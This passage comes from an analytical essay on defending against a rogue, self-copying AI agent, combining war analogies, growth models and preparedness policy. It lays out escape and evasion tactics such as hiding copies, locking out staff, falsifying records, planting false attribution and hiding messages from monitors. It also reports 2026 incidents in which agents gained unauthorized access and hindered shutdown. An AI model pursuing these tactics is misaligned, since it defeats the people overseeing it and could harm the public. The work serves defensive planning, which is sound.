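By October 25, Israel had crossed the canal and surrounded 30,000 to 40,000 Egyptian soldiers. But the United States and the Soviet Union pressed both sides into a ceasefire, and a peace treaty in 1979 promised Egypt the whole of the Sinai. Sadat could gain from a war that was going badly because he needed to change Israeli and American minds, which he could do without destroying the Israeli army.

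### The quick victory of 1940

France had already mobilized when Germany invaded. Germany won by moving faster than French and British commanders could react, and before Britain and the United States had produced many of the weapons they were planning. German tanks crossed the Meuse River, reached the English Channel ten days after the invasion began, and cut off the best Allied armies in Belgium.

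France still had a navy and an overseas empire, and some of its leaders wanted to continue the war from North Africa. But Marshal Philippe Pétain's new government asked for an armistice, and most French forces obeyed. Germany had broken the main French army, and Pétain's government was willing and able to end the fighting for nearly the whole country.

Britain had evacuated about 338,000 Allied soldiers from Dunkirk, and its government refused to make peace. Four years later, Britain helped to liberate France. Germany had defeated France decisively, but the victory wasn't permanent because Germany couldn't reach the countries that still had resources to mobilize.

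Israel's quick victory in June 1967 also failed to last. Israeli aircraft destroyed 304 Egyptian planes on the ground, most of them in about three hours, and Israel won the war in six days. But Egypt rejected Israel's terms, rebuilt its forces with Soviet help and attacked six years later.

The gains from an early attack therefore seem to last only if the attacker destroys or seizes what the defender needs to mobilize, ends the defender's will or authority to continue, or gains a position that the defender can't retake.

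### Destroying or seizing the means to respond

To mobilize against a rogue agent, defenders would need data centers, networks, trained staff and officials with the authority to use them. An agent inside a company's systems might lock out the staff or falsify the records they rely on. In the July 2026 incident, agents gained control of more of OpenAI's infrastructure while the company was preparing to shut them down. When an agent takes over a chip, it gains computing power and the defenders lose it. The most dangerous case may be one in which defenders are using copies of the same model to search for the agent.

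But the agent would have to do this in many places at once. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, spread over many sites, and people at each site can cut the power by hand. Germany faced the same problem in 1941 against an enemy whose reserves were spread over a continent.

The agent's dependence on other people's power stations and networks would also limit what it could attack. Israel could bomb Egyptian airfields because its own aircraft flew from elsewhere, but an agent on rented servers couldn't wreck all the power and networks without stopping its own copies. It could still damage things it didn't need, such as the systems that defenders use to talk to one another. Its dependence on shared infrastructure would also make it harder for defenders to decide whether to cut the power, because that would shut down their own AI systems too.

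An agent could also try to slow the response, as the Egyptian commandos did. It might plant evidence that a foreign government was responsible, or flood security teams with false alarms. Losing copies of itself this way would be a much smaller setback than losing the commandos was for Egypt. But every attempt would give investigators more evidence, and the delay would have to be long enough for the agent to finish something more lasting.

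### Ending the will or authority to continue

No government could surrender to a rogue agent on behalf of the whole world, the way Pétain's government did for most of France. If one government gave in, others could keep hunting for copies of the agent on their own networks. An open attack might also unite people who would otherwise have argued for months, as Pearl Harbor did.

The agent may not need anyone to surrender. It could make itself useful enough that customers and officials resisted shutting it down, or threaten enough harm that governments preferred to leave it alone. Sadat's example suggests that limited demands would work better than unlimited ones. An agent that asked only for some servers and a promise not to delete it might divide its opponents, who would have to consider whether it would keep the bargain once it was stronger.

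An agent that could kill most people wouldn't need to persuade them, because too few would be left to organize a response. This is the most complete way to prevent mobilization, but the agent's own machines would gradually fail unless robots could already do the work of the people it killed.

### Gaining a position that nobody can retake

Hiding copies of itself in many places might be an agent's easiest lasting gain. A copy can sit on a disk for years without using anything, whereas an army needs food and fuel every day. Finding every copy might be impossible, as OpenAI's trouble in shutting down one model on its own computers suggests.

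A stored copy of an AI agent does no harm until somebody or something runs it. If defenders controlled access to large numbers of chips, the agent could survive for years without being able to do much. It could still try again, but the defenders would now know about it.

A stronger position would be one that protected itself, such as an independent industrial base or a weapon that deterred attack. Japan meant its island bases to work this way, but they failed because the United States could build ships faster. An agent's base would have to grow faster than the forces sent against it, or stay hidden or under a government's protection until it could defend itself.

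*If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* is more pessimistic. This page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence could find a route that defenders had left open, perhaps by founding a religion or buying robots. It also argues that the only realistic time to stop a superintelligence is before anyone builds it. If an agent were that far ahead of the defenders, they would gain little by mobilizing sooner.

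This argument is serious for an agent with no near equals, but it applies much less well to one that escapes while defenders have many systems of similar ability. An attacker may also find an open route and then fail to hold what it leads to. Egypt got through Israel's sand barrier in a way Israel hadn't expected, but was in serious trouble two weeks later.

### The advantage of staying hidden

Hiding gives an attacker a longer mobilization window by lengthening the detection stage. Egypt and Syria managed this for only a few days, because they couldn't conceal their armies and had to disguise what the armies were for. Egypt massed its troops under cover of an annual exercise and announced the demobilization of 20,000 soldiers two days before the attack. Its platoon commanders learned of the war six hours before it began.

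The deception worked largely because it fit what Israeli intelligence already believed. Its officers were convinced that Egypt wouldn't start a major war without a stronger air force, so they explained away the unusual troop movements they saw. People who are convinced that current AI systems can't survive outside a laboratory could also explain away signs of a rogue agent, and an agent that knew this could exploit that belief.

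Sadat's secret nearly came out because he needed help. He and Syria's president told the Soviet Union about the attack, and the Soviets began flying their officials' families out of both countries. Israel noticed the flights, and a highly placed Egyptian source gave it the final warning. An agent that worked only with its own copies would have fewer people to betray it, but one that recruited human allies or bought specialized equipment would run much the same risk as Sadat.

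The more copies of itself a rogue AI runs, the harder it is to keep them all hidden. If defenders had a 0.1 percent chance each day of noticing any given copy, a single copy would have about a 90 percent chance of staying hidden for 100 days. The chance that 100 copies would all stay hidden that long is only about one in 22,000, assuming each detection is independent of the others. The first detection would hurt the AI less if defenders took that copy for an ordinary intruder, and more if its files or payments led them to the other copies.

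Waiting also gives the defenders time. An agent that kept its original model would fall behind, just as Germany's position got worse while Russia rearmed. Switching to a newer model would help only if the new model shared the agent's goals.

### Where the comparison with states breaks down

The attacking armies were strongest at the start, then lost soldiers and vehicles as they advanced and their supply lines grew longer. Germany lost the use of 25 to 30 percent of its transport vehicles in the first month of the 1941 invasion. A rogue agent could start with one copy and become stronger every week, so the failure of those armies is only weak evidence that an agent would fail too.

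Unlike an agent, a state has a capital that an enemy can occupy and leaders who can order everyone to stop fighting. Defenders who caught one copy of an agent and made it agree to terms might have no way to bind the other copies. But a newly escaped agent has no farms, mines or power stations of its own, as a state does, so defenders might be able to stop it by denying it chips and electricity, even if they never found a center to attack.

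Five campaigns are also too few to estimate a success rate, and these are famous partly because they were close or costly. Less evenly matched wars often end quickly and attract less attention. For example, Germany overran Poland in 1939 before Poland had finished mobilizing, although Poland was much weaker.

The failures also don't show that an attacker would be deterred. Japan's leaders doubted they could win a long war, but they attacked because they expected their position to get worse. An AI that expected developers to delete or retrain it might accept poor odds for the same reason. A failed attack can also do enormous harm. Germany never defeated the Soviet Union, but about 27 million Soviet people died in the war.

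## Comparing the agent's growth with the defenders' delay

A rogue agent has limited time to do something the defenders can't undo. Two calculations compare that time with how fast the agent grows. The first estimates whether the agent could gain a dangerous share of the world's compute before the defenders' redirected resources take effect. The second estimates how many copies the defenders would then have to remove each day. All the inputs are illustrative, and readers can replace them with their own.

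### Reaching a dangerous share of compute

Suppose the agent controls a share a of the world's AI compute and would become dangerous at a larger share b. If its share doubles every d days, it needs log₂(b/a) doublings. It gets there before the defenders respond if

d × log₂(b/a) < T

where T is the mobilization delay, counted from the day the agent has share a.

If a = 0.01 percent and b = 1 percent, the agent must grow from 1,600 to 160,000 of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. The larger number is about half of the Memphis site that Anthropic rented. This growth takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 doublings. With a 90-day delay, the agent reaches b before the defenders respond if each doubling takes less than 90 ÷ 6.64 ≈ 13.5 days.

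| Delay | Agent wins if it doubles faster than every | The same, if the world's compute triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 18 hours | 18 hours |
| 30 days | 4.5 days | 4.4 days |
| 90 days | 13.5 days | 12.8 days |
| 2 years | 110 days | 74 days |

The last column matters because the agent's share depends on everyone else's chips too. The world's stock of chips roughly tripled in 2025, and at that rate it doubles about every 230 days. If the agent's stock doubles every d days, its share therefore doubles at a rate of 1/d − 1/230 per day. In a similar example from Epoch AI, if the two largest independent developers quadrupled their compute each year while the world tripled its own, their share would take about two and a half years to double.

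Growth in the world's chip stock makes almost no difference to an agent that doubles its chips every 10 days. An agent that doubles them every 100 days would need about 3.2 years to reach 1 percent of the world's stock, instead of 1.8 years if that stock didn't grow. But if the agent needs a fixed number of chips for its plan, rather than a share of the total, growth in the world's stock doesn't delay it.

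### Removing the copies

Defenders who respond after the agent has spread have to remove copies faster than it adds them. A population of N copies that doubles every d days adds (ln 2 / d) × N a day, so the removal capacity R, in copies a day, must satisfy

R > (ln 2 / d) × N

With 10,000 copies at detection and a doubling time of 10 days, defenders who acted at once would need to remove about 690 a day. If they wait W days after detection, the population grows by a factor of 2^(W/d) and the requirement grows with it:

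R > (ln 2 / d) × N × 2^(W/d)

After 60 days there would be 640,000 copies, and defenders would have to remove about 44,000 a day. If one responder could find and remove two copies a day, an immediate response would need about 350 people. A response starting after 60 days would need 22,000, more than a fifth of the world's estimated 100,000 incident responders.

Small differences in removal capacity can decide the outcome. Defenders who started immediately and removed 760 copies a day, 10 percent more than the minimum, would eliminate the population in about 35 days. If they removed 620 a day, 10 percent less than the minimum, the population would double in the same time. The defenders might struggle to tell these two situations apart for the first week or two.

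Two copies a day per responder may also be optimistic, because defenders have to check many machines to find each copy. When a traveler brought Ebola to Nigeria in July 2014, health workers stopped the outbreak after 19 secondary cases. They traced more than 800 contacts and made 19,000 home visits, or about 1,000 for each secondary case, according to Frieden and Damon (2015), in *Ebola in West Africa*. Defenders could use AI agents to do much of the equivalent work on computer networks, but only where the agents had access.

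### The cost of waiting

Delay multiplies the problem defenders face by 2^(W/d). As with COVID-19 infections, the problem doubles with each doubling time they wait.

In September 2014, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the CDC modeled how a late response would affect the larger Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, they simulated a program that raised the share of patients in treatment units from 10 to 70 percent over 90 days. The epidemic would peak at 1,335 new cases a day if the program began on September 23, and at 4,178, or 3.1 times as many, if it began 30 days later.

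Cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days, so under the formula a 30-day delay multiplies cases by 2.8 to 4. A second 30-day delay raised the figure to 10,184 cases a day, and the simulation ended before the epidemic peaked. The CDC's model also assumed that cases would keep growing exponentially until the response took hold, so its agreement with the formula isn't independent evidence about the real epidemic. The agreement does suggest that the formula is still roughly right when a response builds up over three months instead of arriving all at once.

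### Mobilizing gradually

Most defenders would do something while they prepared to do more. This helps a great deal, because removing a copy early does more good than removing it late. If the population doubles every 10 days, one copy today would become four by day 20, so removing one today does as much good as removing four on day 20.

If R(t) is the number of copies removed on day t, defenders eventually win if

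sum over all days of R(t) × 2^(−t/d) > N

Suppose the defenders face 10,000 copies and have almost no capacity to remove them at first, but can remove 100 more each day than the day before. They remove 100 copies on the first day, 200 on the second and so on. The population keeps growing at first and peaks at about 13,600 around day 9. The defenders remove the last copy after about 23 days, when their capacity has reached only 2,300 a day.

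By contrast, defenders who spent 60 days preparing and then began removing 40,000 copies a day would lose. They would have 17 times the first group's capacity, but the agent would be adding 44,000 copies a day by then. Even with its early start, the first group would be outgrown if it raised its daily removals by fewer than about 48 each day.

This is probably the strongest reason for optimism in either calculation. The earlier simplification, in which the defenders go from M₀ to full mobilization in a single jump, makes their position look worse than it would be if they began with whatever people and chips they could get in the first week. But starting early helps only if the first team can get into the right networks.

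### Growth before detection

The second calculation starts at detection, but the agent starts growing earlier. If it goes undetected for U days, the total delay is U + W, so detecting it a day sooner helps as much as saving a day on converting data centers or writing tools.

In the OpenAI incident, 54 days passed between the agents' first unauthorized internet access and the alert that led the company to stop the tests. If the number of agents had doubled every 10 days, it would have grown about 42-fold in that time.

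Faster growth may also bring earlier detection. Suppose some sign, such as a shortage of rented chips, reliably reveals the agent at 10,000 copies. Starting from 10 copies, an agent that doubles every 10 days would reach that number in about 100 days, while one that doubles every day would reach it in about 10. Defenders would be alerted at the same size in both cases, so the number of removals they need would no longer depend on U, only on the wait after detection. This effect is weaker if the agent hides well, since it could pass 10,000 copies unnoticed.

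### Ceilings, captured machines and skill

A limit on the number of suitable machines could help the defenders more than any increase in their own speed. Suppose only 50,000 machines can run the agent, and its growth rate falls in proportion to the share of them it fills. If the population doubles every 10 days at the start, it would add the most copies when it filled half the machines, at about 870 a day. Defenders who could remove more than that would eventually win even if they waited 60 days. Without the limit, they would need to remove 44,000 a day after the same wait. Fifty thousand copies would also use at most about 0.3 percent of the AI compute running at the end of 2025, so the agent would never reach 1 percent.

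Growth could slow well before it reached the ceiling, as the agent ran out of the easiest machines. In the replication tests by Air and colleagues, one model's success rate fell from 19 percent on the first machine to 9 and 6 percent on the next two, which had different flaws. The ceiling could also rise.

When the agent captures machines from the defenders, it gains compute and the defenders lose the same amount. Suppose the agent has 10,000 chips and the defenders have 20,000 ready for use. If the agent takes 5,000 chips from an unrelated company, the defenders still lead by 20,000 to 15,000. If it takes them from the defenders, each side has 15,000. A loss of 5,000 chips is trivial compared with all the world's compute, so capturing the defenders' machines matters mainly during the mobilization window, when few resources are ready.

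Compute is also an imperfect measure of strength, because one side may use it better. If each of the agent's chips did as much useful work as three of the defenders', it would be as dangerous at 0.33 percent of the world's compute as it would otherwise be at 1 percent. It would need 5.1 doublings instead of 6.6, which saves it 16 days if it doubles every 10 days. If it doubles every d days, an advantage that multiplies one side's strength by F is worth d × log₂ F days. With the same 10-day doubling time, an agent that disabled 30 percent of the defenders' removal capacity would gain about five days.

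It is also unclear how well numbers make up for a lack of skill. Crawley and Tanaka cite tests in which groups of up to 1,024 agents worked on software tasks. Their success rate rose only in proportion to the logarithm of group size, so going from 10 agents to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. If finding a well-hidden copy is similar, the defenders' far greater numbers would help them less than the ratio of compute suggests. Numbers help more with checking a long list of separate machines, since twice as many searchers can check about twice as many machines in a day.

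### Which combinations favor which side

The table applies the first calculation to the slow, middle and fast doubling times estimated earlier, with the world's stock of compute held constant. The delays are roughly those of earlier cases: five days for Hugging Face to detect and contain its intruders, a month for General Motors to ship its first ventilators, a little over 90 days for the international vaccine target, and two years for the United States to reach half its 1944 munitions rate after France fell. Each entry shows the agent's share when the defenders respond or, if the agent reaches 1 percent before then, the day it does so.

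| Delay | Fast: doubles every day | Middle: every 10 days | Slow: every 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Defenders (0.3%) | Defenders (0.014%) | Defenders (0.010%) |
| 30 days | Agent (day 7) | Defenders (0.08%) | Defenders (0.012%) |
| 90 days | Agent (day 7) | Agent (day 66) | Defenders (0.019%) |
| 2 years | Agent (day 7) | Agent (day 66) | Agent, narrowly (day 664) |

In the fast case, only a response as quick as Hugging Face's would arrive in time. But the agent would have to keep growing at the fast rate for nearly a week, which is about as long as seems plausible, so even a modest limit on its growth could change the result. The slow case favors the defenders unless they need years to respond. Even then, the agent wins only narrowly, and only if the stock of compute stays constant. If the stock triples each year, the agent has less than 0.2 percent of it after two years.

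The outcome in the middle case depends on whether the defenders take more or less than 66 days. The delays that are hardest to estimate, such as the time needed to get access to networks, could easily put their response time above or below that number.

Defenders can respond before the agent reaches 1 percent of the world's compute and still fail to contain it. In the middle case, with 10,000 copies at detection, defenders who began 30 days later would find 80,000 copies and would have to remove more than 5,500 a day. If the agent started at 0.01 percent of the world's compute, it would still be well below 1 percent at that point.

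### The inputs that matter most

The doubling time affects the answer most, followed by the delay. The second calculation gives 44,000 removals a day with its original inputs. The next table shows how that number changes when one input is halved or doubled and the others stay the same.

| Input | Removals a day if halved | Removals a day if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Copies at detection (10,000) | 22,000 | 89,000 |
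| Wait after detection (60 days) | 5,500 | 2.8 million |
| Doubling time (10 days) | 5.7 million | 2,800 |

Neither the agent nor the defenders could reach the two figures in the millions. Both imply about 41 million copies, more than the AI chips running at the end of 2025 could support at one or two copies per chip. In practice the agent would reach a limit before then, but it would already hold a large part of the world's compute.

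Halving the agent's growth rate thus helps slightly more than halving the defenders' delay. The doubling time appears twice in the formula because slower growth means both fewer copies when the defenders start and fewer new ones each day afterwards. In the first calculation, the two changes help equally because only the ratio of the delay to the doubling time matters.

The dangerous share matters much less than the doubling time. If the share is 10 percent instead of 1 percent, the agent needs about 10 doublings, and the break-even doubling time for a 90-day delay falls from 13.5 days to 9. That change is small compared with the hundredfold range in estimates of the doubling time.

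A middle estimate of the doubling time can be misleading when the uncertainty is this large. If 5 days and 20 days are equally likely, a plan based on 10 days will provide 16 times the removal capacity needed if the doubling time is 20 days, and less than a hundredth of what the formula requires if it is 5 days. Defenders who plan for the fast case will usually prepare too much.

### Unknown thresholds and opponents who adapt

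The strongest objection to these calculations is that nobody knows what share of compute is dangerous, or whether share of compute is the right measure. An agent that could design a pathogen might need only a few hundred chips and a way to make the pathogen. If it already had both, b would be no larger than a, and the number of doublings would be zero. Faster mobilization would then not help, and the outcome would depend on what the defenders already had ready. An agent that needed its own factories, however, might be unable to do anything irreversible even with 5 percent of the world's compute.

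The result also depends on whether a temporary lead is decisive. Gan models a pause in AI development between two countries, in which the leader can respond in time only if it can detect and answer a secret advance before the follower catches up. With Gan's illustrative inputs, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months a year later, because both countries keep adding chips. A ten-month response would therefore be fast enough at first but too slow after a year. If the follower advances from the start and the leader waits out a three-year pause, the follower takes the lead, but the leader then restarts, overtakes it and reaches the final level of capability first.

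Forecasts of exponential growth also have a mixed record. Meltzer and colleagues estimated that without further measures, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 Ebola cases by January 20, 2015, or 1.4 million after allowing for unreported ones. The whole epidemic had 28,610 reported cases. Meltzer and colleagues had said that case counts as high as their estimates would become very unlikely as the response grew.

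Still, *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) points out that most models of the epidemic overestimated its peak and final size. One reason was that people changed their behavior as they became aware of the danger. Another was that infections clustered in households, so the virus soon ran out of new people to infect nearby. Growth in national case totals looked exponential at first, but growth within districts was usually slower than exponential. This was true even before any large-scale response, in the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began.

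An agent that spreads from one company's network to another could show the same pattern, growing quickly inside each network but spreading much more slowly between them. In the June 2026 network test, the number of copies rose at a roughly steady rate rather than exponentially. For such an agent, 2^(W/d) would overstate how much the agent grows during a long delay, perhaps by a lot.

Frieden and Damon, who both worked at the CDC, defend its model. It predicted that with urgent action, Liberia would have 10,000 to 27,000 cases by late January 2015, and the actual number was between 8,500 and 24,000. Its forecasts for about two weeks ahead were off by less than 10 percent. The model seems to have worked well over short periods, and over longer ones when it included the response. Meltzer and colleagues suggested limiting projections to about three months, while Chowell and colleagues would treat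 any projection beyond a few weeks as a scenario. By either standard, the two-year row in the table of outcomes is much less reliable than the first two rows.

The alarming forecasts also affected the epidemic by helping persuade governments to send staff and build treatment units. A rogue agent could also react to the defenders. OpenAI's repairs in early July 2026 wiped the messages its agents had left for one another. By July 8 the agents were communicating again by encoding messages in directory names, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

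An agent that noticed more of its copies disappearing might stop multiplying and hide the rest, or spend its money on one rapid expansion before the defenders were ready. In either case, its past doubling time would be a poor guide to its later growth.

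## Preparing in advance to shorten the delay

Readiness is the capacity, authority and plans that defenders have in place before a threat appears. It can shorten every stage of the delay, but defenders must fund it continuously and may never use it. As of December 2026, AI companies have done the most work on detection, mainly on their own computers. Governments have done less. Most of the useful examples of how to redirect chips and people come from other kinds of emergency.

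### Detection inside AI companies

Before the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning mostly covered internal coding work. Afterward, the company extended it to the training and testing of its leading models. It also began adding sensors, decoys and programs that regularly check whether its controls work. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour.

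OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a second model that reviews its work, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. Using several layers can reduce the number of false alarms that people must review. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day and the first check wrongly flags 1 percent of them. If later checks dismiss 99 percent of those 10,000 false alarms, people have to review only 100. But the later checks may also dismiss some real alarms, and the 30-minute target does not cover an agent that no monitor has flagged.

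OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current traffic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside test by one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks. With access to OpenAI's code and staff, they assessed how much of the agents' work the company was monitoring and whether agents could disable the monitors. They found several new weaknesses. The exercise covered the system as it stood on July 21, so the newer one needs a similar test. It would be good to add a harmless simulated escape at an unannounced hour and measure how long a person takes to respond.

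### Reporting to other people

Other defenders can't start work until they hear about an incident. The United States has no federal requirement to report incidents involving a company's internal models, according to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures somebody. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows five days for a serious security breach. In the 15 days California allows, an agent that doubled every 10 days would grow 2.8-fold, and one that doubled every day would grow about 33,000-fold.

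Shorter deadlines would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI disclosed its role a day after discovering it. Reports of near misses might have helped more. If OpenAI had told other companies in June that its agents were scanning networks and leaving one another messages, Hugging Face might have recognized its attacker sooner. Aviation has had a similar system since 1976, which lets American pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, with some protection from penalties.

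Several groups want reporting to be compulsory. LawAI, a legal research organization, calls for mandatory reports, the power to investigate serious incidents, and government response capabilities in place before the next one. Route Fifty's *The great AI escape(s)* (2026) suggests that governments could, without a new law, write disclosure deadlines into their contracts with AI suppliers. Those deadlines would cover only the products governments buy, so they might not have covered the July agents, which were running on an unreleased model.

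### Deciding in advance who may act

OpenAI's most valuable reform may be its new rule for handling alerts. The company expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, staff would have needed a reason to let the June 27 hacking test continue, rather than a reason to stop it.

False alarms of this kind are fairly cheap. At the rental price estimated earlier, about $1,700 a month for each H100-equivalent, pausing a job on 10,000 of them for four hours wastes about $93,000. The larger danger is that researchers will press for exceptions if they lose work to false alarms every week. OpenAI was also developing a system to end evaluations if nobody answers a page, and working out who may isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart. A drill could test these arrangements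 by paging the team at 3 a.m. on a holiday and seeing whether anyone stops the right job.

A threshold works best when everyone can see that events have crossed it. US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day, so nobody has to argue about whether the fall is serious. There is no comparable number for losing control of an AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes levels of severity, and at Level 5 corrective measures no longer work. Such levels would speed up a decision only if each came with an action and a named person who could order it.

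Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates two kinds of response. Circuit breakers are automatic, quick to reset and meant for accidents, such as AI systems that interact too fast for people to follow. Escalating measures are for an AI that is working against its controllers. Officials authorize each step and keep it in force until they verify that the threat is gone. The mildest steps affect at most one data center. The next class cuts networks or closes cloud regions, and the most extreme shuts down power and production, which could harm billions of people.

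It makes sense to require more authority for more destructive steps. But the scheme uses the slower process against the opponent that may grow faster, and defenders may not know on the first day which kind of incident they face. The July agents fit neither category well, since they had no plan to escape human control but kept finding ways around barriers. It seems better to automate the mild, reversible steps in both cases and require human authorization for the rest.

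### Emergency powers and a hasty shutdown

The US government has already shown that it can act quickly against an AI model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic decided it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned 18 days later. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that the order followed a 24-hour scramble that began when Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards.

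A one-day decision stage would be short enough for most of the cases calculated earlier. But Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and it is unclear whether any third party had checked Amazon's finding. A customer sued, arguing that the department had no authority to issue the order. The Pentagon had been in a public dispute with Anthropic since at least March, so people could reasonably suspect retaliation. If defenders had been using those models to hunt for a rogue agent, the order would also have taken away their tools.

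Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with emergency powers designed for AI and safeguards against political or industry control. Its decisions would probably be slower than those made in June, but more likely to survive a lawsuit and target the right system. Making each emergency order expire after a few days unless a court renewed it would also limit abuse without delaying the first step.

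Rehearsals are the cheapest way to find out whether such powers would work. The officials whom Smith and colleagues brought together in 2025 had no plan to follow. RAND has since run 26 games about economic disruption from AI, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), and recorded which playbooks and capabilities players thought necessary. Discussion games can reveal where authority is missing, but it takes a drill with real operators to find out whether a cloud company's night shift would recognize an official order as genuine.

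Contacts between countries are weaker still. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime obliges about 80 countries to keep a contact point open around the clock, but it mainly helps police obtain evidence, and neither China nor Russia has joined. Gruetzemacher proposes that countries agree on protocols for shutting down systems in several countries at once and for cutting network links between them. Even a simple agreement to notify other countries of an emergency takeover of data centers could reduce the risk of escalation like that of 1914.

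### Reserving chips, people and access

No government appears to keep a reserve of AI chips for hunting a rogue agent. A small one would be affordable. Reserving 0.1 percent of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would cost about $330 million a year, and those chips could run between 16,000 and 32,000 AI agents. If every ten agents needed one supervisor, the defenders would run short of people well before they needed more chips.

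The chips can do other work until they are needed. Cloud companies already sell cheaper capacity that they can take back with two minutes' notice or less. If customers paid 60 percent of the normal price to use the reserve on those terms, its net cost would fall to about $130 million a year. The contracts would have to exclude hospitals and other essential users, who might otherwise come to depend on the reserve.

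American airlines have had a similar arrangement with the Pentagon since the 1950s. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, they promise aircraft for emergencies and receive peacetime government business in return. The Pentagon called up 18 airliners in August 2021 to help move people who had left Afghanistan. A version for cloud companies could settle the price, the notice period and the list of protected customers beforehand. It should also settle when defenders may read customers' logs. Agreeing on that in advance would probably save more time than agreeing on chips, since getting network access seemed likely to take weeks.

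The European Union has done the most to contract responders in advance. Its Cybersecurity Reserve pays private companies ahead of time to help with major computer attacks, and member countries can use any hours left over to prepare for future attacks. This is a sensible way to avoid paying for idle capacity, but the budget is small, at 36 million euros over three years. Estonia relies partly on volunteers, in a cyber defense unit it created after attacks on its networks in 2007. Neither the reserve nor the Estonian unit was designed to deal with an AI that copies itself.

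Price (2026) warns in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* that if employers assume AI will soon replace people permanently, training and career paths could collapse, leaving society short of people for essential work. This could easily happen in computer security, where AI can take over the junior tasks from which incident responders learn. If defenders then stopped trusting their own AI systems and had to switch them off, they would have few skilled people left.

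Defenders also need strong models before an emergency. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, November 2025) said that US national security agencies had little ability to use the most powerful models for many important defense needs. It blamed missing computing infrastructure and slow procurement, and noted a deep reluctance to pay in advance for protection against threats that may never appear. Executive Order 14409 has since introduced "trusted partners", but FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* points out that this status has no established criteria, so a security company can't tell whether it would qualify. Wide access also adds risk, because every organization that holds a model with fewer restrictions is another place from which someone could steal or misuse it.

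A call-up drill would test all of these arrangements together. Defenders might have one hour to obtain 1,000 chips, start an approved model and search a practice network owned by another company. The drill would be meant to expose minor problems, such as an expired password, which would probably cause the first attempt to fail.

### Isolating systems automatically

OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run inside virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls, so a single flaw shouldn't be enough for an escape. It is also developing a way to stop every evaluation of a given type at once. This could matter a great deal because the company was still finding a version of the main model in use ten days after the July 19 alert.

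Gruetzemacher argues that a circuit breaker should fail safe, meaning that the system it controls disconnects if somebody compromises the breaker. This prevents an agent from escaping by breaking the breaker, but it also lets anyone cause an outage by attacking it. Security software can also cause outages by accident. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. An automatic system should therefore have a limit on how many machines it can disconnect before a person confirms the next batch.

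Shutdowns are also becoming more disruptive. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to the core functions of US critical infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. If a power company uses AI to balance its grid, isolating the data center that runs the AI could cause a blackout. Gruetzemacher recommends strengthening supplies of food, medicine and power so that people could get through a shutdown. Leaders would then be readier to order one, which would shorten the decision stage as well.

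An agent could also take over the defenses. On July 19, agents read secrets inside OpenAI that included credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. An intruder that controlled such a tool could hide its traces, and one that controlled an isolation system could lock out the people trying to stop it. Defenders can reduce this risk by keeping the controls on separate machines with separate passwords and not using copies of the suspect model to run them. They also need a manual way to cut the power.

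The best test of automatic isolation is to use it on working systems. For years, Netflix has run software that switches off its own servers at random, so that its engineers have to build services that survive the loss. A hospital couldn't start with random shutdowns, but it could practice disconnecting one department at a time.

### What a small ready force could buy

A ready force can be useful even if it is too small to win. Take the earlier example, with 10,000 copies at detection, a doubling time of 10 days and a main response that arrives after 60 days. Defenders need to remove about 690 copies a day to stop the growth. If a ready force removes only a share s of that number each day from the start, the population after W days is

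N × [(1 − s) × 2^(W/d) + s]

The table assumes, as before, that each responder removes two copies a day.

| Share of the break-even rate | Responders | Copies after 60 days | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 640,000 | None |
| Half | 173 | 325,000 | 10 days |
| Three quarters | 260 | 168,000 | 19 days |
| Nine tenths | 312 | 73,000 | 31 days |
| All | 347 | 10,000 | 60 days |

The last few dozen responders shorten the delay the most. The full force would cost about $100 million a year, less than the chip reserve, assuming $300,000 per responder per year, which is a guess that includes equipment. Earlier detection would make the force much cheaper. If defenders noticed the agent at 1,000 copies, 35 responders could hold it there.

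The force would need access to the right networks on the first day, and its members would need other work between emergencies to stay in practice. It also wouldn't help much in the fast case, where 10,000 copies double every day. Defenders would have to remove about 6,900 copies a day to stop the number from growing, and a force of 347 would delay the agent by only a few hours.

### How far this is from Drexler's prepared world

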